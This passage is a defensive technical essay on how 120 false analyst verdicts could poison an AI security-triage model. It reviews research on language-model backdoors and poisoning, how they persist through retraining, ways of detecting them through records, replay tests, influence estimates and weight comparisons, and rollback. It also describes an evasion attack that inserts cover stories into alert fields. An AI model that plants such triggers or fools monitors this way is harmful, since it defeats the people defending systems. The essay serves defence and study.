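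Hillel and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share. They suggest this is because the poisoned examples all push the weights the same way, while ordinary feedback pushes in unrelated directions and so does not cancel them. In a test with false financial news, the model gave the false answer 73% of the time even with 10,000 ordinary examples in the training set, up from 34% with no poison. The 2025 version of the paper reports 1,000 poisoned examples in this test, but the 2026 version gives a ratio of 1 to 100, which would mean only 100. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the 73% is poor evidence about the effect of a batch of 120 false verdicts.

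The 2026 version also shows that the attack is weaker than the first results suggested. When the researchers asked open questions instead of multiple-choice ones, the false claims about the animal and the news did not appear at ordinary levels of poisoning. When 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, the claims appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure programming habits, which the model already knew, were easier to bring out and appeared in 60% of answers with only 200 poisoned examples.

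Besides KTO, which learns from single ratings, Hillel and colleagues tried DPO, a training method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They describe the two methods' effects as comparable, but DPO's figure for multiple-choice questions was only 11%. The multiple-choice results are more relevant to security products because a triage model chooses between two labels, "malicious" and "benign", and can already produce both.

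### When honest verdicts help the attacker

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that honest verdicts mixed in with the false ones can make an attack stronger. One of their experiments used wrong labels, like the invented case, though on images. They took a small network that recognises handwritten digits and trained it further on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. The network learned to call those digits 7 when they had the patch. When the patch was on a 5, 6, 8 or 9, which had never carried it in training, the network called only 9.8% of them 7.

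The researchers then added 9,000 correctly labeled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch. This raised the rate of these mistakes on patched images from 9.8% to 60.5%, while the network still made almost none on images without the patch. Adding correctly labeled images of the other digits did not have this effect, so the increase came from the contrast between patched and unpatched examples of the same digits.

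In a triage model, "svc-backup" corresponds to the patch and kinds of alert correspond to the digits. If all 120 false verdicts concern the copying of large numbers of files, they might by themselves teach the model that copying files is harmless. But the company's honest verdicts include file copying on other accounts that turned out to be theft. These rule out that explanation and leave the account name as the likelier reason for "benign". The model might then clear "svc-backup" even when the alert is about stolen passwords, which none of the false verdicts concerned. No one has shown this in a triage model, but the possibility is a good reason to search beyond the kinds of alert in the false verdicts.

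Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. Suppose a training set has $n_p$ poisoned examples and $n_c$ clean ones, and let $q$, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones in everything but the trigger. The strength of the link between the trigger and the behavior is then

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}.$$

The constant $a$ represents the original model's resistance to linking the behavior with the task as a whole, and $c$ represents its resistance to linking the behavior with the trigger. Because the trigger, a name, is a small part of the input, $c$ is much larger than $a$. The researchers chose $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ for illustration. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03, and adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76.

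Both example counts come from the researchers' main experiment. A model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The researchers then trained a copy of the model on those lists, and it still answered Michael in English. After training on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones for other users, it answered Michael in German 72% of the time, although none of the lists contained any German.

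Unrelated clean data had little or no effect on the attack. However much matching data there is, $L$ cannot rise above $1/(1 + c/n_p)$, so a very small amount of poison stays weak. In the German experiment, the model learned nothing from 400 poisoned lists but reached 18% with 500.

Clean data could also weaken the attack once poisoned examples became very rare. Training software processes examples in batches and adjusts the model's weights after each batch. With 500 poisoned lists, the effect faded as the average number per batch fell below one. In the invented case, batches of 128 verdicts would contain about one false verdict each on average, and batches of 16 would contain about one for every eight batches. It is unknown whether the same limit applies to plain wrong labels, though Souly and colleagues planted their German backdoor using batches of a single example.

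### What 120 false verdicts might do

| What the attacker taught | Poisoned examples | Other examples | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To call one user's attacks benign | About 100 | 1,000 | 100% of test alerts | Karlsen and Eilertsen |
| To answer in German after a trigger phrase | 50 to 90 | Up to about 100,000 | Over 80% | Souly and colleagues |
| To choose a false statement, through ratings | 200 | 1,800 | 51% to 65% | Hillel and colleagues |
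| To answer one user in German, through lists of numbers | 500 | 100,000 | 18% | Clarke and colleagues |
| To make a hidden tool call | 750 to 1,000 | 795 to 3,181 | Success from about 1,000 | *SilentCall* |

Attacks need the fewest examples when the behavior is simple and the examples show it openly. A false verdict meets both conditions, since it is a single wrong word attached to the alert. The first two rows are therefore the best guide to the invented case, and version 3's 120 false verdicts exceed the numbers in both. The 60 in version 2 fall in the range where GPT-3.5 was just learning its German. A reasonable guess is that version 3 closes many of the attacks on "svc-backup" that resemble those in the false verdicts, and that version 2 closes some.

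It could easily be wrong in either direction. Real alerts can contain strong evidence of an attack, and the model would have to learn to disregard it for one account. A low learning rate or a few dozen true malicious verdicts on the account might defeat the attack. On the other hand, an account name tends to appear several times in one alert, in the command line, the file paths and the login record. In *PoisonForge* (2026), which tested attacks that make models mention a chosen name or place, poisoned examples with five mentions worked about twice as often as examples with one.

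The company can measure the effect by running the model on known attacks that name the account and counting how many the model closes. Neither the company nor its vendor should dismiss the problem just because only 0.8% of the verdicts were false.

### Other accounts and other alerts

Training on false verdicts leaves no description of which alerts they will affect. The model may clear svc-backup only at two in the morning, which is less than the attacker wanted, or it may also clear "svc-backup2", which the attacker never targeted. If the verdicts had gone into a memory instead, an administrator could read an entry such as "backup job on svc-backup, finance server, around two in the morning" and know roughly which alerts it would affect, even if the model sometimes applied it too loosely.

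Several experiments suggest that when a model learns a response to one name or phrase, it mostly does not apply that response to similar ones. Souly and colleagues tested phrases that looked like the trigger, and most did not set off the backdoor. One model, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the real trigger and about 7% of those with a lookalike. The model that answered Michael in German did not do so for James, Alice, Charlie or Diana.

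*PoisonForge* tried to make models mention any famous name by training them on ten poisoned examples, but the models mostly repeated the two or three names they had seen. Models whose training data contained seven different years, however, produced 39 different years on average, most of which were not in that data.

Other results suggest wider effects. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on a mix of clean examples and examples of cheating under a special instruction. Under that instruction, 15.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned. Under a similar instruction that was not in the training data, the rate was about 10%, compared with 5% for the original model.

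A false belief can also survive a change of wording. *Layer of Truth* (2025) trained false facts into models, which then repeated them in other question formats and, more weakly, in other languages. If triage models behave the same way, changing the layout of the company's alerts would not remove the effect.

None of these experiments used the names of accounts or computers. Such names often follow a pattern, so "svc-backup" and "svc-backup2" have far more in common than Michael and Diana. Clarke and colleagues say they did not test names resembling Michael. An effect on one service account may plausibly reach others with nearly the same name, but nobody has measured this. The company should test neighbouring accounts and other hours of the day before it concludes that only one account is affected.

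### Whether honest feedback wears the effect away

Whether honest verdicts entered after an attack gradually correct the model depends largely on how the vendor retrains it. In the invented case, the vendor trains each new adapter on all verdicts to date, so the false ones are included every time. A year after version 3, the training set would hold 35,000 verdicts, and the 120 false ones would make up only 0.3% of it. If the number of false verdicts matters more than their share, a year of honest verdicts would change the model very little.

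Another vendor might train the previous version of the weights only on new verdicts, and this later training can help weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues put all their poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning and followed them with clean ones. After about 100,000 clean examples, the backdoor had almost disappeared. At 5,000 verdicts a quarter, the company would need five years to collect that many.

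Examples that opposed the behavior worked much faster. Souly and colleagues took the GPT-3.5 models that answered in German after the trigger and trained them on German questions with English answers. A hundred of these examples cut the success rate to below 30%, though not to zero, even when they didn't contain the trigger. In triage, the closest equivalent would be correct "malicious" verdicts on alerts like the ones the attacker had marked benign.

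Earlier findings were less encouraging. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) described backdoors in Anthropic's Claude models that survived the usual safety training, especially in the larger models. Later results vary a good deal with the type of attack. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) report in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* that ordinary backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of clean training. They then designed a backdoor that lost almost none of its effectiveness.

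They chose a trigger for which learning the backdoor moves the weights in much the same direction as learning the honest task, so honest training also strengthens the backdoor. Finding such a trigger requires access to the model's internals, which someone with a stolen analyst account would not have. But "svc-backup" might happen to work in a similar way, because every true verdict that a nightly backup is benign pushes the model in the direction the attacker wants. This is speculation, but if it is right, an attacker has one more reason to choose an account with a long, innocent record.

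Two papers from 2026 show that later training varies widely in how well it removes poisoned behavior. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), the attacker poisoned the written reasoning a model learned from, and further training on clean data lowered the attack's success rate only from 81% to 80%. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained agents with one backdoor and then trained them again to install a second. This erased the first backdoor in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the others, it survived whole or in part, or the old trigger set off the new behavior. The first backdoor never survived intact when the two triggers were of the same kind, such as two place names. Installing a second backdoor is very different from training on honest feedback, so the 56% doesn't predict how often such feedback would repair a triage model. But the experiments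 do show that later training can change a model a great deal and still leave an old association in place.

These experiments did not include a further problem that arises in triage. Malicious verdicts on the target are the most likely to correct the model, but analysts can only enter them for alerts they see. Once the model closes the alerts on "svc-backup", analysts stop entering those verdicts unless the vendor sends some closed alerts to people to check. If the vendor also counts the model's own closures as benign verdicts, every attack the model misses becomes another false example in the next round of training.

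## Looking for false verdicts in the records and in the model

The company in the invented case discovered its 120 false verdicts on 15 November. Two weeks earlier, its investigators might have known only that a theft of files had been traced to "svc-backup" and that the triage model had closed every alert about that account. Whether they could find the false verdicts from there would depend mainly on whether anyone had kept the training records. If so, the search would not be much harder than searching an agent's memory. It would be much harder with only the model's weights, because the investigators may be able to work out which account the model favours, but probably not which verdicts caused this.

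### Searching a memory

A memory holds text, so an administrator can list the entries, search them for "svc-backup" and, in a product that records authors, see who wrote each one. The text does not show whether an entry is true. As an example of useful feedback for a Security Copilot agent, Microsoft gives a note saying that emails from hrtools.com come from the customer's HR training vendor, so the agent should not flag them unless a link leads to malware. An attacker who controlled that domain would write much the same note. The administrator can check the note by calling the HR department, but at five minutes a call, checking a thousand notes would take about two working weeks.

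Length is also a problem. The guides that Chen and colleagues produced from analysts' verdicts were 4,100 to 7,600 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, short enough for an operator to read. A rival method called ACE, which keeps adding rules, produced playbooks of 18,000 to 58,000 tokens from the same alerts, and the longest would be more than 40,000 English words. Chen and colleagues call such a playbook hard to audit, which seems fair.

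A guide of this kind may also contain the attacker's lesson in words the attacker never wrote. Chen and colleagues' software gives a language model the alerts that the current guide got wrong and prompts it to revise the guide. The prompt includes a warning that similar alerts with different verdicts often differ in some other way, and an instruction to find that difference and make it a rule. If 120 file thefts on the account "svc-backup" are marked "benign" and similar thefts on other accounts are not, the difference is the account name, and the model might well write a rule that excuses that account, along with a plausible reason. Searching the guide for the account name would find that rule but miss a vaguer one about scheduled jobs outside working hours.

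The main safeguard in that software would not catch either rule. The software accepts a guide only if the guide misses none of the attacks in a sample of past alerts, but it treats the recorded verdicts as correct. The guide therefore doesn't have to catch an attack that someone marked "benign", and if it sends that attack to an analyst, the software counts this as an error to repair.

Still, all of this is readable. If two notes contradict each other, an administrator can see both and ask both authors. A trained model has no such list, so an investigator has to work from the records behind it, from its answers or from its internals. There are four main searches, roughly in order of cost:

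| Search | What it needs | What it can identify | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training records | Stored verdicts with analyst, time and comment | Individual verdicts | Customer or vendor |
| Replay test | A way to run test alerts through the model | The target | Customer or vendor |
| Influence estimates | The records, the weights and a known bad decision | Verdicts worth checking first | Vendor |
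| Comparison of weights or activations | The weights, the base model and often other fine-tuned models | At best, part of the target's name | Vendor |

### Why one missed attack proves little

The model may have closed those alerts through ordinary error. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Jérémy Canale simulated a large company based on Google's public descriptions of its infrastructure, with 26 kinds of attack and harmless activity that resembled them. Canale trained an adapter for a four-billion-parameter Qwen model in one pass over 1,208 correctly labelled alerts, then tested the adapted model on 345 alerts from new runs of the simulation. Every kind of attack in the test had also appeared in training.

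The model closed 156 of the 159 false alarms, but it also closed 50 of the 186 alerts about attacks, or 26.9%. The same model without the training closed 84% of the attack alerts, and Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a commercial model, closed 45%. These figures come from simulated alerts and a single training run, so another company's rate could be different. But if a model can close more than a quarter of attack alerts without any poisoning, the closed alerts on "svc-backup" are a reason to investigate but don't yet show that the feedback was poisoned.

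An attacker can also get an alert closed by writing a cover story into it. Canale gave an automated attacker control of fields that a real intruder could write to, such as a program's name or the reason for requesting emergency access. The attacker saw only the verdict and could try again. Within eight attempts, flash-lite closed 56% of the attacks that it had not closed in their original form. One successful entry was a program name that described a debugging session as authorised by the operations team. This kind of attack leaves no trace in the training data. An investigator can check for it by removing the suspicious text and running the alert again, before trying the alert with a different account name.

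Canale addressed ordinary error with a policy that limits which alerts the model may close. An earlier stage gives each alert a risk score, and any alert scoring 0.9 or above goes straight to an analyst. The model may close the rest only if it answers "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.9. This confidence rule had no effect on the fine-tuned models, which reported exactly 0.9 every time because every training example had contained that number.

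The limit on risk mattered more. In Canale's three runs, the complete system detected 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached analysts regardless of the model's answer, through this rule or a separate fast path for severe signals. Of the other 25, the model trained for one pass over its data lost 15, and a model trained for two passes lost none. Under such a policy, false verdicts could hide only the attacks that depend on the model's answer, so the investigators should look first at lower-risk alerts.

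### Grouping the training records

The easiest search is a database query that groups the verdicts by the analyst account that entered them, the account named in the alert, and the date. Suppose twelve analysts take alerts in turn and have recorded 180 verdicts on "svc-backup" since May. If the work had fallen evenly, each would have recorded about 15, so an analyst account with 130 would stand out. The dates would show when that run of verdicts began.

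Other columns in the records also help. In the invented case, the attacker kept reusing an honest analyst's comment, so a search for repeated comments would find the batch even if the attacker had spread it over several analyst accounts. Login records may show that the verdicts came from an unfamiliar address. The analyst whose account was used can also review the list and identify the entries they didn't make, but an insider who entered false verdicts would not point them out.

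An uneven pattern can have an innocent cause. One analyst may handle all the backup alerts because nobody else understands the backup system, or a new version of the software may have set off a burst of harmless alerts in May. So the investigators have to use the query to choose some of the original alerts and then check the evidence in them.

Disagreement between analysts is weak evidence of poisoning by itself. Chen and colleagues treat it as normal because two analysts may judge the same alert by different standards or know different things about it. The analyst whom colleagues contradict most often could easily be the most careful person on the team. And the attacker's verdicts may attract no disagreement if no one else reviews those alerts.

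Software can look for wrong labels too. It usually divides the records into, say, five parts, trains a model on four of them and uses it to predict the verdicts in the fifth. It repeats this until it has predictions for every part, then lists the verdicts that differ most from the predictions. This works well enough for isolated mistakes, because most similar records are labeled correctly and the model's predictions follow those labels.

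This method can fail badly on a coordinated batch. If the software divides the 120 false verdicts evenly, each of the five models trains on 96 of them. Each model learns to classify alerts on "svc-backup" as harmless, so its predictions match the other 24 false verdicts. Published tests do not always cover this situation. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025), for example, tests the detection of wrong labels in models with adapters, but it uses errors made by flipping 20% of the labels at random. Random errors do not reinforce one another the way 120 false verdicts about one account do.

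The remedy is to divide the records by date or by analyst instead. Version 1 of the company's model was trained in March without any of the false verdicts, so the investigators can compare its verdicts with the 10,000 recorded since then. It will disagree with many honest verdicts, about 1,700 if it matches human labels 82.6% of the time, as CrowdStrike's reasoning model did. If it also disagrees with 100 of the false ones, only one in 18 of the verdicts on the resulting list is false, and checking them all at about an hour per alert would take one person nearly a year. Grouping the list by account makes the search manageable, because 100 of the entries concern "svc-backup" while the rest are probably scattered across many accounts.

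If the investigators want to know whether a suspicious batch could have changed the model, a fair test would compare a model trained on all 15,000 verdicts with one trained on the same set without the batch. Training a test model on the batch alone could miss its effect, because Clarke and colleagues found that some poisoned data does little until clean data accompanies it. In another of their experiments, they trained a Qwen model on 600 questions from a user named Michael, each answered with an obsolete bird name from a book published in 1838. When Michael asked about other things, the model sounded like someone from the 19th century in about 8% of its answers. Adding 20,000 examples with other users and bird names that are still in use raised this to 72%.

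All of this requires that the records still exist. If the vendor has deleted the training set, the company's own case files are a partial substitute, but the vendor may have filtered the verdicts or added to them before training.

### Replaying known attacks

A replay test needs no training records. The tester takes alerts about known attacks, perhaps from old incidents or security exercises, and rewrites them to concern a chosen account. The account name has to change everywhere, including in file paths and login records. The tester then runs the alerts through the model and counts how many the model closes.

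The target is probably on the company's list of accounts, and a company with 5,000 accounts can test every one. This sort of search is hopeless for an ordinary hidden trigger, which could be any phrase.

The trouble is that a clean model also closes attacks. Let $p$ be the share of malicious alerts that a clean model closes and $m$ the number of alerts that the tester runs for each account. If the results are independent, the chance that an innocent account has all its alerts closed is $p^m$. Among $N$ innocent accounts, the expected number that look guilty is

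$$N p^m.$$

The models that Karlsen and Eilertsen trained on correct labels closed 20% and 71% of the target's malicious alerts, which makes an enormous difference:

| Clean model closes | Alerts per account | Chance that all are closed | Innocent accounts flagged out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 1 in 10 million | Practically none |
| 26.9% | 10 | 1 in 500,000 | 0.01 |
| 71% | 10 | 3.3% | 163 |
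| 71% | 21 | 0.075% | About 4 |
| 71% | 25 | 0.019% | About 1 |

Ten alerts per account are plenty for the better model. With the worse one, ten would leave the real target mixed in with 163 innocent accounts, so the tester needs at least 21.

Flagging only accounts with perfect scores is too strict. A poisoned model might close only 80% of the attacks on its target, in which case it would close all ten just 11% of the time. A lower threshold with more alerts works better. Suppose a clean model closes 27% of the alerts, and the tester runs 20 per account and flags any account with 14 or more closures. The test would catch the 80% target about nine times out of ten, and would flag fewer than one of 5,000 untargeted accounts on average.

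These calculations assume that the alerts are independent, which they often won't be in practice. If all ten are small variations on one alert, the model may close all of them or none. At a clean rate of 71%, the tester could then flag as many as 3,550 innocent accounts instead of 163. Results also varied with the kind of attack when Canale tested one model on kinds missing from its training data. The model closed 25 of 56 alerts about emergency access without an emergency, but only 5 of 27 alerts about the other kinds. Running the same alert twice doesn't help either. When Canale repeated a run of flash-lite on its least random setting, all 169 verdicts were the same.

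The best protection is to test every account with the same varied set of attacks and compare the results. If the model closes an alert only when it contains the name "svc-backup", the name is the likely reason, but a closure that happens with every name is not evidence about that account. A vendor can make the comparison more sensitive by reading the probability that the model gives to "benign". If this were 0.30 with most names and 0.65 with "svc-backup", neither figure would close an alert at a threshold of 0.7, but the difference would be worth following up.

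Clearing a model takes more alerts than accusing it. If the tester runs $n$ independent alerts and the model closes none, the closure rate $r$ could still be above zero. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a clean result would happen only one time in twenty:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With no closures in 10 alerts, the true closure rate could still be as high as about 26% (the approximation gives 30%). Lowering that limit to 5% takes 60 alerts with no closures, and lowering it to 1% takes 300.

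Most triage models close some attacks even when they are clean, so a more realistic aim than zero is to show that the model closes no more attacks on the account than a clean reference model does. If both close around 27% and the tester runs 300 alerts through each, the difference between them still has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, so the test could miss a weak effect.

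The computing is cheap. At 21 alerts for each of 5,000 accounts, the test needs 105,000 answers. Canale paid between $0.0008 and $0.009 per call for commercial models, so the test would cost between $84 and $945. The small fine-tuned model handled 11 alerts a second on one powerful graphics processor, so it would finish in under three hours. That would cost around $12 at Canale's price of about $190 to reserve a processor for two days. Getting the vendor to run 105,000 fake attacks without sending them to analysts, triggering automatic responses or adding the results to the next training set is harder.

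A replay test can miss a narrower target. If the model clears alerts for "svc-backup" only at two in the morning, test alerts set at noon won't reveal the problem. Testing every account at every hour would take 2.5 million alerts and about 64 hours on the same processor. At a clean rate of 71%, it would also flag around 90 innocent combinations. Adding the program name and the server would make the search unmanageable, so it makes sense to start with any leads from the records.

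The test also works on memory products, where it could reveal the effect of a false note that is too vague to find with a text search. An administrator who learns the target this way can then go back and read the notes. With a trained model, the test result alone identifies the target but not the verdicts responsible.

### Tracing a decision back to verdicts

Influence functions are meant to fill that gap. As *IF-GUIDE* (2025) explains, they estimate how a model's output would change if someone added or removed one training example, without training the model again. The idea is to give that example slightly more weight and calculate how the output responds. Let $f$ be the output of interest, such as the model's score for "benign" on an attack that it wrongly closed. Let $L_i$ be the loss on training example $i$. The standard formula is

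$$I_i = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L_i.$$

Here $\nabla L_i$ measures how the example's loss changes with each weight, and $\nabla f$ how the output does. $H$ is a table of how the loss curves as pairs of weights change together. A large positive $I_i$ means the example pushed the model towards closing the attack. The vendor can calculate $I_i$ for all 15,000 verdicts and check those with the highest values first.

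$H$ has a row and a column for every trainable weight, so exact calculations with it require a great deal of computation for a large model, as *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) points out. Researchers therefore use approximations. Adapters help because they have far fewer trainable weights, and *DataInf* (2023) concludes from an error analysis that its approximation is especially effective for models fine-tuned with adapters.

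That is encouraging but limited. The analysis concerns how closely a shortcut matches the formula, and the formula itself may not predict well what retraining would do. The formula works best for small changes to a model that has finished learning, and removing 120 verdicts from which the model learned the same thing is not a small change.

Influence scores can also be low for false verdicts that the model has learned well. With the loss described earlier, the size of an example's push on the model's score is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model now gives to the recorded label. Once the model has learned a false verdict, $p$ might be 0.99, which makes the push only 0.01. An unusual but honest verdict that the model still gets wrong, with $p$ at 0.2, has a push of 0.8. Other things being equal, the honest verdict's influence score is 80 times as large. A vendor can reduce the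 problem by calculating influence on copies of the model saved earlier in training, before it had learned the false verdict so well.

The influence of a particular verdict can also vary by chance between training runs, because the order of the examples and the adapter's random starting values differ. *f-INE* (2025) accounts for this by using a statistical test to estimate influence. It tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B by fine-tuning the model on a training set with added biased instructions about Joe Biden or abortion, then estimating how much each example affected the model's sentiment towards that subject.

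A vendor could use the same approach to test whether its own estimates are reliable. It would add 100 false verdicts about an invented account to a copy of the training data, train a test model on that copy and count how many of the 100 appear among the 100 highest scores. The method is useful if 80 do, but if only five do, the investigators are better off with the database query. Even with a good ranking, they would still have to check the verdicts, because a true verdict about a nightly backup may have pushed the model in the same direction as the false ones.

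### Reading the weights and activations

The most ambitious search looks for the target inside the model, without training records or a list of accounts. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained small language models to answer questions about capital cities correctly unless a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" came first. With the phrase, the models agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. Khilar then tried to find the phrase without running the poisoned models.

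The method starts by subtracting the weights of a clean fine-tuned model from those of the suspect. Call the difference for one matrix $\Delta W$. For each token $k$ in the vocabulary, let $x_k$ be the list of numbers that normally reaches that matrix when the token comes up, measured on the trusted base model. The size of

$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\, x_k \rVert$$

shows how strongly the training changed the model's response to that token. By itself this is almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model affects many of the same tokens. Khilar therefore compared each token's figure with its average $\mu(k)$ and its spread $s(k)$ across pairs of clean models:

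$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}.$$

The method repeats this over the early layers and returns the token with the highest score. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" from 49,152 candidates. It found a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, across two model families.

Some of the method's conditions suit a vendor. It needs about five clean models fine-tuned from the same base, and a vendor with hundreds of tenants already has hundreds of adapters. The clean models do not have to be trained for the same task, though the vendor would have to assume that most of its other tenants' data is honest. An attacker who controls the training can defeat the method completely by adding a penalty that hides the trigger, but someone with a stolen analyst account does not have that control.

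Other conditions suit the method less. Khilar tested no model above half a billion weights and did not use adapters. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, about sixteen times the share of false verdicts in version 3. The number of poisoned examples was closer, at roughly 250 compared with 120 in version 3. Model size may be the bigger obstacle. Khilar cites a detector that separated poisoned models perfectly from clean ones at 1.5 billion weights. At seven billion, it rated a poisoned model as more suspicious than a clean one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

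The method would miss an account called "48213" because it ignores tokens made of digits and anything shorter than three letters. For "svc-backup", it might return "backup", which is common in unpoisoned alerts, or "svc", which could mean any service account. Finding "svc" would still be useful, because if the company has 300 service accounts, the investigators can run a replay test on those and leave out the other 4,700 accounts.

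Other researchers compare activations, the numbers that pass through a model as it processes text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran a model on ordinary web text before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*). They translated this difference into words. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations as the model generated text, which made a model trained on false facts about baking produce text about cakes in response to an unrelated request.

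An AI agent used the results to infer what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. It identified the broad subject for 91% of them and scored at least four out of five for detail on 30%. An agent that could only chat with the models, even with 50 attempts, identified the subject for 39% and reached that detail score on 1%.

This would be very unlikely to reveal "svc-backup". The trace appears because all the training examples have something in common, and the company's 15,000 verdicts have the subject of security alerts in common. Only 120 of them are false. When Minder and colleagues mixed the narrow training data with an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents' average score never rose above two, the score for identifying only the general subject.

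*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trains an adapter to describe in words what fine-tuning has taught a model. The adapter could name a hidden topic even when the topic came up only after a kind of trigger that was absent from the adapter's training, such as an invisible character in the question. But the topic is what the model does after the trigger appears, and investigators of a poisoned triage model already know that it calls attacks benign. They need to find the account name that triggers this.

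Of these methods, only Khilar's has a realistic chance of pointing to one account, and nobody has tried it on a triage model. A hit would not show how to repair the model, or whether the backdoor still works. When Khilar restored the original values of all the weights the method had examined, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The method also ranked the trigger first in another model, where later training had destroyed the backdoor.

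## Containing the damage and returning to an earlier version

On 15 November the company in the invented case has its list of 120 false verdicts, and version 3 of the model is still closing alerts. Repairing the model will take weeks, but the company can stop the wrongful closures the same day. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends at least one measure a team can carry out within 60 minutes, before anyone knows the root cause.

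Published advice differs on what to do first. *LLM Data Poisoning*, a checklist on GitHub, lists returning to the last good model first, then halting training. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) puts forensic copies, including copies of the weights, before containment. Copying first protects the evidence better, but the model could keep closing alerts about real attacks while someone makes the copies. The company can avoid most of this conflict by starting with a step that destroys no evidence.

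### The first day

The vendor should turn off automatic closing so that alerts wait for an analyst. It should also hide the model's suggested verdict, because a tired analyst might accept it without checking.

Turning off automatic closure for every alert is expensive. The company's analysts record 5,000 verdicts a quarter, or about 54 a day. If the model closes 61% of all alerts, as Sophos's system did, it closes another 85 a day. Reviewing those at an hour each would take about eleven more analysts. Turning off automatic closure only for "svc-backup" might add one alert a day, but would leave the neighbouring accounts exposed. If the company's 300 service accounts produce a tenth of the closures, turning it off for all of them would add eight or nine alerts a day.

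I would therefore stop everything for half a day, run the replay test on every account, and then narrow the stop to the accounts that look affected plus the other service accounts. Half a day's backlog is about 40 alerts. A vendor with a policy like Canale's, which sends high-risk alerts to analysts regardless of the model's output, could also temporarily lower its risk threshold.

Next, the company locks the stolen analyst account, and the vendor freezes training. In this case the next training run is six weeks away, but a product that retrains after every decision could learn from more false verdicts within minutes. The freeze has to cover deployment too. Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, has a fine-tuning option that deploys a new model as soon as its training succeeds. With that option on, a job already running could replace the model during the investigation.

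Next, the company needs to copy the verdict records with their authors, times and comments, and the vendor needs to copy every model version, the training files and the settings. *Fine Tuning* shows that Microsoft's service records the base model, files and training settings for each job, which would establish what went into each version. The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends logging which model version gave each answer. Without that log, nobody can tell later which alerts versions 2 and 3 handled.

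The company should export the event logs behind the closed alerts now. If it keeps logs for 180 days, those from 1 July, when version 2 went into service, will be deleted on 28 December, long before anyone has reviewed all the alerts.

Only after this does the vendor switch versions.

### What rollback needs

Rollback is simplest when the adapter is a separate file. Hugging Face's software supports the type of adapter that Hu and colleagues introduced. It can load two adapters onto one base model and switch between them, or remove both and return to the base. To roll back, the vendor needs version 1's adapter and the exact base model it was trained on. An adapter adjusts the weights of that particular model, so it generally won't work on a newer one.

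Vendors sometimes merge the adapter into the base because the model then answers faster. The merged file for version 3 holds only the sum

$$W = W_0 + B_3A_3.$$

Nobody can work out $W_0$ from $W$ alone. If the vendor still has $B_3$ and $A_3$, it can subtract them, apart from small rounding errors. Otherwise it needs the original base or the old merged file for version 1. One merging command in Hugging Face's software keeps what is needed to undo the merge, while another doesn't keep the adapter in memory, so the vendor's ability to undo the merge may depend on which command an engineer chose months earlier.

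A rollback can look complete but be incomplete for two reasons. Some variants of the method change the base weights before training starts, so removing the adapter does not restore the original model unless the vendor saved the adapter in the right way. A triage model may also have a classifier on top that the vendor trained in full alongside the adapter. Restoring only the old adapter would then leave version 3's classifier in place.

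Returning to an earlier version of the model also means restoring the instructions it was trained with. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* warns that a tuned chat model may perform worse if its standing instructions differ from those used in training. If the vendor rewrote the instructions in August, version 1 has to run with the March text.

### What fine-tuning services keep

If a security vendor trains its model on a cloud company's service, the cloud company's rules partly determine which earlier versions of the model survive. The vendor's customers may never have seen those rules.

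To roll back, the vendor needs the finished model from an earlier job, because the checkpoints from version 3's job all come from the same training file. Microsoft's service saves a checkpoint, a working copy of the model, after each pass through the training data, and the three most recent are available when the job ends. Even a checkpoint from version 3's first pass has trained on all 120 false verdicts, though it may have learned them less thoroughly.

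Microsoft deletes a deployment that nobody has used for 15 days, but it keeps the tuned model, which costs nothing to store and can be deployed again. If someone has deleted version 1, the vendor may be able to rebuild it from the March training file. According to Microsoft, the same settings and random seed should give the same result, with rare exceptions.

That requires the training file. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, does not store training data after the job ends, according to its *Encryption of custom models*, so the vendor's own storage holds the only copy. OpenAI keeps training data until the customer deletes it, according to a copy of its terms at ConductAtlas. AWS also lets vendors encrypt models with their own keys, and it can no longer open a model once the vendor withdraws the key. A responder who revokes every key as a precaution might therefore make version 1 unusable along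 with version 3.

A stored version can also expire. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, including their tuned versions, on 14 January 2027. From 6 January, customers can no longer start fine-tuning jobs themselves. If the invented case took place in 2026 on one of these models, a vendor that returned to version 1 on 15 November could use it for 60 days and would have 52 days to start training a replacement. Microsoft has announced a later shutdown date, 31 March 2027, for tuned GPT-4o on its own service. A vendor that runs an open model on its own machines has no such deadline, but has to keep the files itself.

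### Which version to return to

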